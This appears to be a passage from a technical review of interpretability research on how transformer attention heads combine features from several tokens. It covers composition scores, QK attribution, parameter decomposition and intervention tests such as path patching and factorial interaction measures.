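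He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, measured the sharing more directly. They trained replacements for the attention layers of Pythia-160M, which have 12 heads each. Every replacement had about 6,000 much smaller heads, each of which writes in only one direction, and used 64 of them at any position. The researchers then counted how many of the original heads it took to account for 90% of each small head's output:

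| Original heads needed | Share of small heads |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

Studying one original head would therefore give an incomplete picture of about half of these units. The paper's main text says that only about 25% are spread across several heads, but that figure seems to count only those that need three or more. He and colleagues also tried to find small heads linked by Q- or K-composition, but their early attempts failed. Their method did, however, recover the induction circuit in a two-layer transformer.

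Even the previous-token head, the simpler half of the induction circuit, may share its function with other heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, in which one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Most other heads in its layer also attend to recent tokens. The study traced this attention to one component of the query weights and one of the key weights, both spanning several heads. Ablating the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. There was weak evidence that the heads read different information, so together they might move more information than one head could. Breaking the weights into parts that can span several heads could make shared functions easier to find.

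Some functions do depend on only a few heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examined how models match verbs to singular or plural subjects. A small group of late heads carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural, and often one of them scored above 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. But no model had the same top three heads at training step 143,000 as at step 2,000.

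In May 2026, Luger, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They want a behaviour that is hard to understand in any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together. The averages from multi-token transcoders do not show such a behaviour. The three heads that carry word pieces in Llama 2 7B might be worth examining, because their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

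### Heads with several jobs

A head may also join tokens only some of the time. Earlier research had described one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 as measuring line width, the number of characters since the last line break. Luger and colleagues looked at its behaviour on ordinary text and found three jobs:

- **Years:** the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
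- **Words:** it splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".
- **Lines:** the head attends from one line break to an earlier one and computes the line's width, with help from heads in the previous layer that count characters.

The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three jobs. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the jobs are distinct, but they use clusters to suggest hypotheses. A better test would be to split the head into three and check that the parts together reproduce the original.

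The first two jobs look like the gathering step of a composition head, though the study did not test whether later components use the pieces together. A researcher who knew this head only from the work on line width would have had no reason to consider it. Removing the head would disrupt all three jobs at once. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the general point that ablation can show that such a head matters without showing what it does.

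Knowing the head's jobs is also not enough to predict its behaviour. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones. Tokenization does not explain the cutoff, because the tokenizer splits the years up to 1999 in the same way. The cutoff was not apparent from the attention maps or the analysis of features, and Luger and colleagues do not explain it.

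Heads that do more than one job may be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. The study confirmed this for one head in layer 10 by showing that removing it hurt performance on two different tasks more than removing any other head in the layer.

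The 90% figure could be too high, because features that look unrelated may serve one abstract purpose. Luger and colleagues describe a head that helps with multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and dialogue. Their best guess is that in all three tasks the head finds and copies content that the model has marked as relevant, but they aren't fully convinced.

It's also unclear whether the problem grows with model size. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* says that it appears to, but *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) found the opposite trend. Among the heads it could classify, the share with functions in more than one category fell from 38% in GPT-2 XL to 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. That study tested only a fixed list of relations, so it would have missed any function not on the list.

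Splitting heads into smaller parts may make composition heads easier to find. *Beyond Components* (2025) breaks a head's weight matrices into directions and reports that directions within one head perform different functions. This is plausible because, as Luger and colleagues point out, a head can write in many directions at once. A neuron writes in only one, so its meanings can be told apart only with the help of other neurons. The line-width head could write the parts of a year in one set of directions and the width of a line in another, and later components could read either.

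### A difference of degree

Induction heads present some of the same difficulties. Some match rhymes or categories, and Feucht and colleagues found others, called concept induction heads. When they removed 32 token-copying heads from Llama 2 7B, the model often paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly. In OLMo 2 7B, some of the strongest concept induction heads had been good at copying single tokens earlier in training.

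Induction can also be shared among several heads. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that induction heads add their contributions together, with some redundancy. He et al. measured how much each head in Pythia-160M contributes to induction. The largest value was 4.00 and the next was 0.89, so one head contributes far more than any other, but it is not the only contributor.

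The line between induction heads and other types isn't sharp either. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt demonstrates. Few heads were in both groups, but in most models the top heads of each type outscored about 90% to 95% of all heads on the other type's test.

Induction is easier to look for because researchers began with a clear case in a small model and could then look for variations on it. With their newer tools, they also seem to find induction more easily than anything else. Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain attention patterns through matching pairs of query and key features. In almost every version, roughly a thousand induction features contributed almost everything, yet the method still reproduced the patterns poorly. They suspect a flaw in its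 design, and such a method could easily miss composition heads.

The weak results so far may therefore reflect poor tests, or composition heads may not be a distinct type. Many heads might gather features from several tokens as part of other work, without any group specialising in it. If a specialised group does exist, heads that join the pieces of words should also tend to join split years and idioms. The line-width head fits this pattern for words and years. The idiom heads in Gemma 2 2B fit it less well, because different idioms relied on different combinations of these heads. Testing every head of one model on words, years and idioms would give a clearer answer.

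## Finding candidate heads from weights, attention and features

Even a small model has too many heads to test each on every kind of input, so researchers first need a shortlist. They can make one from the model's weights alone, from its attention on chosen text, or from the features that make a head attend where it does.

### Scoring pairs of heads by their weights

Elhage and colleagues score a pair of heads by how well the directions the earlier head writes match those the later head reads. For K-composition, the score is

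$$C_K = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

where (1) marks the earlier head and (2) the later one. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ measures the overall size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The product in the numerator describes the route from a token through the earlier head into the later head's key, and dividing by the two norms keeps the score between 0 and 1. For Q-composition, the transpose $W_{QK}^{(2)\top}$ takes the place of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$, and for V-composition $W_{OV}^{(2)}$ does.

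A two-dimensional residual stream illustrates how the score behaves. The matrix $\text{diag}(1,0)$ keeps the first dimension and discards the second.

| Later head | Earlier head | Score | What the later head can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 0) | diag(1, 0) | 1 | Everything the earlier head writes |
| diag(1, 0) | diag(0, 1) | 0 | Nothing the earlier head writes |
| diag(1, 0) | diag(−1, 0) | 1 | Everything, with the sign reversed |
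| diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 0.71 | Everything, in two dimensions |

The last row scores less than 1 although the heads match perfectly, because the highest possible score falls as heads use more directions. Two perfectly matched heads that each used 64 directions equally would score 0.125. Unrelated heads score above zero. In a stream of 768 dimensions, two randomly oriented matrices score about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Most of the heads in their two-layer model scored far below this baseline, which suggests that training had kept those heads from interfering with one another.

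The score does not depend on signs, as the third row shows, so it does not show whether a later head attends to matching tokens or avoids them. Elhage and colleagues checked this separately for the induction heads, using the eigenvalues of the matrix that compares the current token with the token before each candidate. The eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, which means tokens tend to match themselves.

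The more serious limitation for finding composition heads is that the score measures whether a later head can read an earlier head's output, not whether either head joins tokens. Two previous-token heads could have a high V-composition score yet only move one token's identity two places. A head that gathers word pieces for an MLP might have low scores with every later head, because no later head has to read its output directly.

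The same idea extends to MLPs. For a model with one layer, and leaving aside normalisation, Elhage and colleagues write the input to the MLP's neurons at position $q$ as

$$W_I W_E\, t_q + \sum_h \sum_k A^h_{qk}\, W_I W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_k$$

where $W_I$ is the matrix through which the neurons read the stream. The first term gives the effect of the current token on each neuron, and the second gives the effect of every token that a head brings in. A researcher could use these two tables to look for a neuron that "ble" excites directly and "ta" excites through a particular head. This would be a candidate for joining "table", and the search would involve no text at all. In deeper models it is harder, because earlier layers have already changed what the head reads.

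The formula also connects Goldfarb's hypothesis to older image networks. If each head always attends to the neighbour in one fixed direction, the sum becomes a convolution, in which a neuron has separate weights for each neighbouring position. Eight such heads could bring in a patch's eight neighbours and preserve their arrangement, which a single head that averaged them would lose. Elhage and colleagues cite Cordonnier and others, who proved this equivalence and found that vision models often have many heads that attend to a fixed offset in the grid.

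### The corrected diagram

Elhage and colleagues published a diagram of these scores for their two-layer model in 2021. It showed almost no Q- or V-composition. The only strong links were K-composition between one previous-token head in the first layer and the induction heads in the second. They concluded that most heads took no part in composition and worked roughly like a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

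The diagram was wrong because of a bug in a library they had written to speed up calculations with these matrices. The library changed the order of matrices in a product. This is safe for some quantities, such as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the nonzero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

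Then $AB$ equals $B$ and has a norm of 1, while $BA$ is zero.

For K-composition, the library should have calculated the norm of the first of these products but calculated that of a reordered version such as the second:

$$W_Q^{(2)\top} W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} \qquad\qquad W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} W_Q^{(2)\top}$$

In the second product, $W_V^{(1)}$ multiplies $W_Q^{(2)\top}$ directly, so the result can be large only if the earlier head reads some of the same directions as the later head's query. This is true of induction, where the previous-token head reads "D" at one position and the induction head's query reads "D" at another. Other kinds of composition need not have this overlap, so the faulty score detected induction well but missed much of the other composition.

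In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. That head is a reasonable candidate for a composition head because it brings several tokens to one position, where later heads read the result. Elhage and colleagues noticed that other two-layer models develop a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that induction heads can match longer sequences. If these induction heads match on several gathered tokens at once, their softmax uses the tokens jointly. We can't conclude this from the corrected score, which would be just as high if each induction head used only one of the tokens.

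### Splitting a head into channels

The score works less well in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied it to GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already found which heads work together on the Mary and John sentences. Heads with a known connection did not reliably score higher than heads chosen at random.

One likely reason is that two heads may communicate through only a few of the directions they use. Suppose the earlier head's matrix is $\text{diag}(10, 1)$ and the later head's is $\text{diag}(0, 1)$. The later head uses only the weaker direction, but the pair scores only about 0.10 because the stronger direction accounts for most of the earlier head's norm. If we split the earlier head into $\text{diag}(10, 0)$ and $\text{diag}(0, 1)$, the first part scores 0 and the second scores 1.

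Merullo and colleagues make this split with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part measures the input along one direction, $v_i$, and writes the result along another, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts, and Merullo and colleagues calculated a composition score for each.

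The connections then stood out. One of the 64 parts of an S-Inhibition Head in layer 8 had a Q-composition score with a Name Mover five standard deviations above the average for those parts. By comparison, the largest of 64 random numbers from a normal distribution is usually two or three standard deviations above the average. A duplicate-token head in layer 3 connected to the S-Inhibition Heads mainly through two of its parts. Starting from a single part of one S-Inhibition Head, Merullo and colleagues could pick out much of the circuit from the weights. They already knew the circuit's structure, though, which made the search easier than it would be in an unfamiliar model.

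These channels also affected the model's behavior when it ran. Deleting the highest-scoring part of one S-Inhibition Head usually reduced the Name Mover's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" by 7% to 14%. Merullo and colleagues then replaced a head's whole output with different multiples of the direction that this part writes. Negative multiples shifted the Name Mover's attention away from whichever name came first, and positive multiples shifted it away from the second, whether or not that name was correct. The channel therefore carries a name's place in the order, not the name itself, like the pointers in the binding experiments. Two heads can have a strong, causally important link even if neither joins the features of two tokens.

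A narrow channel has limited capacity. In another task, the model read a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and had to name the missing object. Merullo and colleagues varied the strengths of three parts of the S-Inhibition Heads and found that different regions of this three-dimensional space directed the Name Mover to different positions in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented. Setting the three strengths to match the correct object's position raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects, but only to about 51% for eight.

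Merullo and colleagues also used the scores to look for heads that nobody had linked to this Name Mover. The strongest new candidate was head 3 of layer 8. On 84 pairs of short texts, it gave about 35% of its attention to a noun that suited the current verb, as in "I see the pork. I am eating", and about 5% when the verb did not fit, as in "I see the pork. I am drinking". The head therefore seems to respond to whether two words fit together. But when they added a multiple of the direction written by the head's strongest part, the Name Mover's attention to the expected word rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between examples. The weights were enough to identify the head as a candidate, but not to determine what it does for the Name Mover.

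The method failed on one of the best-understood connections in the model, the K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. None of the previous-token head's parts stood out. This may be because a single direction can encode "first name or second name", but induction has to pass on the identity of any token in the vocabulary, which takes many directions. A head that gathers word pieces also has to pass on many identities, so the method might miss it too.

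Merullo and colleagues also say they cannot calculate Q- and K-composition scores for models with rotary position embeddings. These embeddings insert a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so a head has no single $W_{QK}$. In principle, a researcher could calculate a separate score for each distance.

### Measuring attention to a known unit

Weights show which connections are possible, but researchers need to run the model to see where a head attends. HeadVis finds induction heads by averaging each head's attention over pairs of tokens that fit the induction pattern. A similar score could find heads that read the pieces of a known unit, such as a word, a year or an idiom.

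Let $q$ be the position of the last piece and $U$ the set of earlier pieces. Two numbers describe how the head attends to them:

$$S = \sum_{k \in U} A_{qk}, \qquad N = \exp\left(-\sum_{k \in U} p_k \ln p_k\right), \quad p_k = \frac{A_{qk}}{S}$$

$S$ is the share of attention that goes to the earlier pieces. $N$ is the effective number of pieces that receive this attention, so $N$ is 1 if one piece receives all of it and 3 if three pieces receive equal amounts. The table shows three invented heads at the last piece of "ant + ic + ipa + tion".

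| Head | Attention to "ant", "ic", "ipa" | $S$ | $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole word | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.0 |
| Previous-token head | 0.02, 0.03, 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| Attends mostly to the start marker | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.09 | 3.0 |

Only the first head has high values for both. A two-piece word has only one earlier piece, so $N$ is always 1 and a previous-token head gets a perfect score. A head that attends evenly to the last few tokens would also score well on every long word. A researcher can remove these false positives by subtracting the head's score on tokens that are the same distances apart but don't form a unit, such as "the cat". Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector, as Elhage and colleagues do in their attention maps, reduces the influence of tokens from which the head copies very little.

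Other false positives are harder to remove. A head in a late layer may attend to all the pieces of a word after earlier layers have joined them. A head may also read the pieces to measure the width of a line, or pass on their features separately without any later component using them together. The score doesn't measure what the head writes or how later components use that output.

There will also be false negatives. Busigin and Pinter found that the middle pieces of a long word carry information from the first piece, so a head that attends only to "ipa" may bring in information about "ant" even though its $N$ is 1. A head that does several things can also get a low score if the test mixes different kinds of unit. For the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues sorted pairs of tokens with fixed rules, such as counting a pair as a year if a three-digit number came immediately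 after "1". Scoring each kind of pair separately with such rules would show that a head reads years even if it ignores most long words.

### Breaking an attention score into pairs of features

Attention maps and weights do not show why a head attends to one position rather than another in a given text. Kamath and colleagues address this with QK attribution, which divides an attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

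They first train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer. These approximate the stream at each position as a sum of active features. With $f_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ at the query position, $g_j$ for the strength of feature $j$ at the key position, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ for the features' directions,

$$x_q = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j g_j\, d_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

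The vector $b$ is a constant, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Substituting both sums into the attention score $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$ gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j \;+\; \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

If 50 features are active at each position, the double sum has 2,500 terms. Kamath and colleagues list the terms by size and read the feature descriptions for the largest. The expansion is exact for a standard attention layer once they replace any normalisation step with a linear approximation. Rotary embeddings require a further adjustment.

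Each term in the double sum is zero if either of its features is absent, so a head's score can respond to a combination of two tokens, one at the query position and the other at the key position. This is a kind of joint use, but its direct effect is only to change where the head attends.

To find out which heads are worth examining, Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings. If feature $s$ at one position contributes to feature $t$ at another in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

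$$f_s\, f_t\, \left(d_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, d_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention from the position of $t$ to that of $s$. A large loading means that this head carried much of the contribution. They calculate loadings only between neighbouring layers, because the number of possible routes through several heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They could have used multi-token transcoders for this, but found that these built up larger errors across layers.

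A composition head should have large loadings from features at several positions to the same later feature. Because loadings add up, they can identify a head that gathers information but cannot show that a later component requires all of it.

### Aunt Sally

Kamath and colleagues tried the method on Claude Haiku 3.5 with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". Their earlier analysis had shown that information about "Sally" travelled from the first mention to the end of the text, but not why the model attended to that first mention.

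The head loadings pointed to a small set of heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". According to the QK attributions, these heads attended to "Sally" both because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. This differs from the "Dursley" circuit, in which the key only has to encode which token came before.

The feature for an aunt's or uncle's name requires information about two tokens, because "Sally" alone does not identify an aunt. Kamath and colleagues traced how information about "Aunt" reached the position of "Sally". Nearly all the strong connections went through the same few heads. These heads' attention depended mainly on a query feature for a first name and a key feature for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." In this example the heads behave like previous-token heads, but they attend to the previous token at least partly because of its meaning.

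To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues chose heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They changed the strength of the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only in the part of the calculation that determines where those heads attend, and left the information the heads copy unchanged. When they removed the feature, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts, so the model needs the feature to find the right name.

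They had to change surprisingly many heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers start attending there and compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. This supports their explanation, although they did not identify which heads compensate. It also means that removing a single candidate head may have little effect even if the model normally relies on it.

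The heads that bring "Aunt" to "Sally" are good candidates for composition heads because they meet the first two conditions of the working definition, and the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name looks conjunctive. Kamath and colleagues did not test whether the feature needs both parts. It might be partly active on "Sally" without "Aunt", or on any word after "Aunt".

A variation on the text suggests that the next step uses the two features together. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". The relevant heads matched "Mary" in the query with a feature in the key marking that the previous token was "Mary". Independently, they matched the aunt-or-uncle feature in the query with the same feature in the key. "Mary" in the query did not interact strongly with the aunt-or-uncle feature in the key. In the idealised case with no such cross-terms,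 the two matches add to the score, and the softmax then gives a position that matches in both ways more attention than the two separate matches would suggest, as in D'Angelo and colleagues' induction head. In practice, many more query-key feature pairs contribute, including one that makes these heads tend to attend to names in general.

### Heads that check whether two words fit

In another case, attention seems to form the conjunction itself. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes"; when they changed the colour to red, it answered "No". They found no clear evidence of the method they had expected, in which the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

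They found two groups of heads that compare the colour with "banana" directly. At the position of the colour, one group attends to "banana" if the colour fits, and the other if it does not. In the first group, the features for "yellow" and "banana" together raise the attention score, while those for "red" and "banana" lower it. The second group does the reverse. When the first group attends to "banana", it writes a feature for a plausible property at the position of the colour. The second group writes a feature for a contradictory statement.

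Separate contributions from the colour and the fruit could not produce the right answers in general, because how plausible a colour is depends on the fruit. A yellow banana and a red tomato are plausible, but a red banana and a yellow tomato are less so. This is the same problem as the red-up and blue-down puzzle. The heads can solve it because their attention scores multiply features from two positions.

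Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of both groups of heads. The first group then attended less to "banana" and the second attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling one head's output could change the answer, and scaling several heads strengthened the effect. The same heads behaved similarly when the model checked whether 18 + 5 = 23.

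This is among the best feature-level evidence for the joint use that the working definition requires. Information about "banana" reaches the position of the colour, and the feature there depends on both words. But the heads record only whether the two words fit and do not build a representation of a yellow banana. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary and have not established which relations these heads can check.

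Kamath and colleagues showed that, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the model finds its answer using a feature at "1945" that represents a correct answer. This feature appeared to depend on both the question and the date, which would make it another conjunction. They could not trace how the model forms the feature, because errors in the sparse autoencoders obscured the contributions from other tokens. QK attribution is also limited to explaining one attention score at a time, so researchers have to look for competition between positions by hand.

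### Tracing a feature back to an earlier head

The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a" shows how a feature can lead back to an earlier head. Luger and colleagues started with sentences about countries and cities, in which this head attended most to the city that did not belong. They took the head's query for each country and its key for each city from short phrases naming the place, subtracted the average over all countries or all cities, and compared the queries with the keys. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (mean cosine similarity −0.47) and had almost no relation to the keys of other cities (+0.01). In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17. The head's weights therefore reverse the sign, which makes it attend less to places that belong together.

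The word "a" is not a place, so this rule did not seem to apply. In the QK attribution, the strongest pair was a feature for Ivory Coast in the query and a feature for Zambia in the key at "a". Luger and colleagues therefore replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", which removed most of the attention. Lusaka, Zambia's capital, had almost the same effect, leaving attention at 0.10 compared with 0.08 for Zambia.

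The researchers worked backwards from a single attention weight to find the earlier head that had brought information about Zambia to "a". They used HeadVis to rank the model's heads by their attention from "a" to the charity's name. The OV circuit of one of these heads wrote exactly the features that the later head was reading, which is an example of K-composition.

The evidence is stronger for the later head than for the earlier one. Changing the country tested what the later head responds to, but Luger and colleagues inferred the earlier head's role from its attention and weights and did not report the effect of removing it. The position of "a" holds information about both "a" and Zambia, but the later head's response seems to depend on Zambia. The earlier head may therefore have only moved a feature, without combining the two tokens into one feature.

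### Splitting weights by what they do

QK attribution explains individual cases, while composition scores apply to a whole model but don't account for how it uses its weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* combines elements of both. Like singular value decomposition, its method splits each weight matrix into parts that read one direction and write another, but it chooses the parts by their effect on the model's output. It also allows more parts than the matrix has dimensions, so different functions can overlap in the same space.

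A second network learns to predict which parts the model needs at each position of a text. Training rewards it for marking as few parts as possible, but requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when researchers weaken the unmarked parts in any combination, including those chosen to change the output most. This prevents the method from labeling two parts unnecessary just because their effects cancel when both are absent.

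In the four-layer language model, about 10,000 parts remained in use across the whole network, and on average the model needed 205 of them at each position. The attention in the second layer used only 15 parts for queries and 48 for keys. If $v_c$ is the direction that part $c$ reads from the residual stream and $u^h_c$ is what it writes into the query or key of head $h$, the QK circuit for two tokens at distance $\tau$ is

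$$W^h_{QK,\tau} = \sum_c \sum_{c'} v_c \left( u_c^{h\top} R_\tau\, u^h_{c'} \right) v_{c'}^\top$$

Here $c$ runs over the query parts, $c'$ over the key parts, and $R_\tau$ is the rotation from the rotary embeddings. The method can therefore handle models for which Merullo and colleagues could not calculate a score. With 15 query parts and 48 key parts, there are only 720 pairs to inspect. The two directions in each pair are the same for every head, and only the number in brackets changes with the head and the distance.

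This can separate functions that share a head. The query part behind attention to recent tokens is active almost everywhere, and it also pairs with a key part for punctuation, line breaks and some common words. The model needs this key part at about 16% of positions. The second pair acts over longer distances and contributes to attention in most of the layer's heads, including the one that usually attends to the previous token. Ranking whole heads would have mixed the two functions.

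One pair, which comes closer to joining words, has a query part that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and a key part that responds to "it". A related key part responds mainly to "there" and "here". The query part is strongly active on most of these verbs, but the model usually needs it only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, as in "it is" or "there seems". The verb and the earlier word therefore affect attention jointly, mostly in one head and less in another. The study did not trace how later layers use the information these heads move, so it is unclear whether the model forms a single feature for the phrase.

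The decomposition is also imperfect. When the researchers kept only the parts marked as necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. Some verbs also attended to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so a pair the decomposition identifies may join unrelated words as well as the right ones in "it is".

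## Testing candidate heads by intervention

Researchers find out what a shortlisted head contributes by changing something inside the model and measuring the result. They use four interventions to answer increasingly specific questions.

| Intervention | What the researcher changes | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the head | Its whole output, which becomes zero or an average | The model needs something the head supplies |
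| Patching its output | Its whole output, which takes its value from another input | The head carries information that differs between the two inputs |
| Path patching | Its output, but only as one later component reads it | The later component uses that information directly |
| Patching one branch | Its output, but only in a later head's query, key or value | The information affects where the later head attends (query or key) or what it copies (value) |

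Ablating a head can lower accuracy even if the head does not join features from several tokens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes that zeroing a head can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and that replacing its output with an average reduces this risk. A head may also matter only because it supplies the same constant on every input.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions of patching by what they test. Putting a value from an altered input into a normal run tests whether the model needs the original value, while putting a normal value into an altered run tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. The split-word experiments were of the second kind, since they copied attention outputs from successful runs into failed ones.

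Path patching narrows the change to one connection. Let $a$ be what the earlier head writes at position $q$ in the normal run and $a'$ what it writes there on the other input. The later component reads $x_q - a + a'$, while the rest of the network still reads $x_q$. To test only the query of a later head, a researcher calculates

$$\text{query} = W_Q\,(x_q - a + a'), \qquad \text{key} = W_K\,x_k, \qquad \text{value} = W_V\,x_k$$

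If altering the earlier head's contribution to the later head's query changes the later head's attention and the model's answer, the connection is Q-composition. If nothing changes, the information may still reach the later head through another component.

### The indirect object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 for the sentences about Mary and John is the usual reference case for these methods. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. The induction heads rely on previous-token heads for their keys. The S-Inhibition Heads copy the repetition signal through their values. In the last step, the S-Inhibition Heads turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" through Q-composition.

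Wang and colleagues established these connections by path patching. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) checked whether a method without interventions would also find them. They started at a receiving head in GPT-2 small and divided the credit for its output among the earlier components that contributed to its queries, keys and values. They ranked the earlier heads in each branch over 100 sentences.

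| Earlier heads | Later heads | Branch | Median rank | How often they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition | Name Movers | Query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token | S-Inhibition | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction | S-Inhibition | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token | Induction | Key | 3 | 98% |

The ranking also distinguished between branches. In the Name Movers' keys, the S-Inhibition Heads had a median rank of only 10 and appeared 48% of the time.

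These ranks leave out the heads in the first layer, and some get worse when those heads are included. Chen and colleagues suspected that first-layer components contribute whether or not a sentence involves the task, and compared the original sentences with versions in which no name repeats. In those versions, the heads from the published circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often. The ten strongest heads outside the circuit dropped by at most 19 points, and first-layer components hardly changed. A large contribution is therefore poor evidence that a head has a specific role in the task, unless the contribution shrinks when researchers remove the task.

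The check started from known connections, so it shows that the method ranks those highly, but not how many false positives a researcher would have to rule out in an unfamiliar circuit.

A model can also solve a version of this task without any such circuit. Adhikari's one-layer model reaches perfect accuracy with two heads, neither of which can use the other's output. Its task was much simpler, with only 60 possible inputs, all of which were in the training data. When Adhikari trained the same design without position vectors, accuracy fell to about 70%.

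In Adhikari's two-layer model, cutting off the query, value and key branches one at a time causes accuracy losses that add up to far more than 100%. These losses are not shares of a total, because the model's answer on one input can depend on several branches at once.

The link between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers is well tested, but it mainly carries a name's place in the order of names, so these tests don't show that a head joins features. To test for joining, a researcher has to vary two features separately.

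### A test for joint use

A researcher can test a candidate head by measuring the interaction from the working definition of a composition head, $I = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$. This takes four runs, each measuring the same quantity $y$, with both features present, each feature alone, and neither. The interaction is 0.5 for the toy neuron with a threshold and 0 for a plain sum. This general test comes from factorial experiments, which vary several factors in every combination, and is not an established procedure for finding composition heads.

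A nonzero result is not enough, because an interaction can arise without any joining. One cause is saturation. Suppose each feature independently adds 2 to the log-odds of an answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. The interaction in the probability then depends on where the model starts:

| Starting point | Quantity | Neither | One | Both | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely answer | Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
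| | Probability | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Even chance | Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| | Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The features contribute separately in both cases. The interaction in the probability arises because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

Competition for attention has a similar effect. Suppose a head gives the start marker and any token with feature A or B the same score, and ignores everything else. Tokens with the features together receive two thirds of the attention when both are present, half when one is, and none when neither is. The interaction is

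$$I = \tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

although the head would treat any other pair of such tokens in the same way.

Several controls help to separate these cases from joining:

- **Mismatched pairs.** If "ta" and "ble" interact because they form "table", two equally common pieces that form no word should interact less. Saturation and competition would affect both pairs.
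- **Swapped order.** A feature for "table" should not respond to "ble" followed by "ta". This control does not apply to combinations such as sums, where order is irrelevant.
- **Measurement at the receiving position.** Measuring the residual stream or a neuron where the features meet avoids the curve at the model's output and any joining that happens later.
- **Frozen attention.** Repeating the runs with fixed attention weights removes competition. It also removes genuine joint use inside the softmax, such as the match between "yellow" and "banana", so a researcher should compare the results with and without it.

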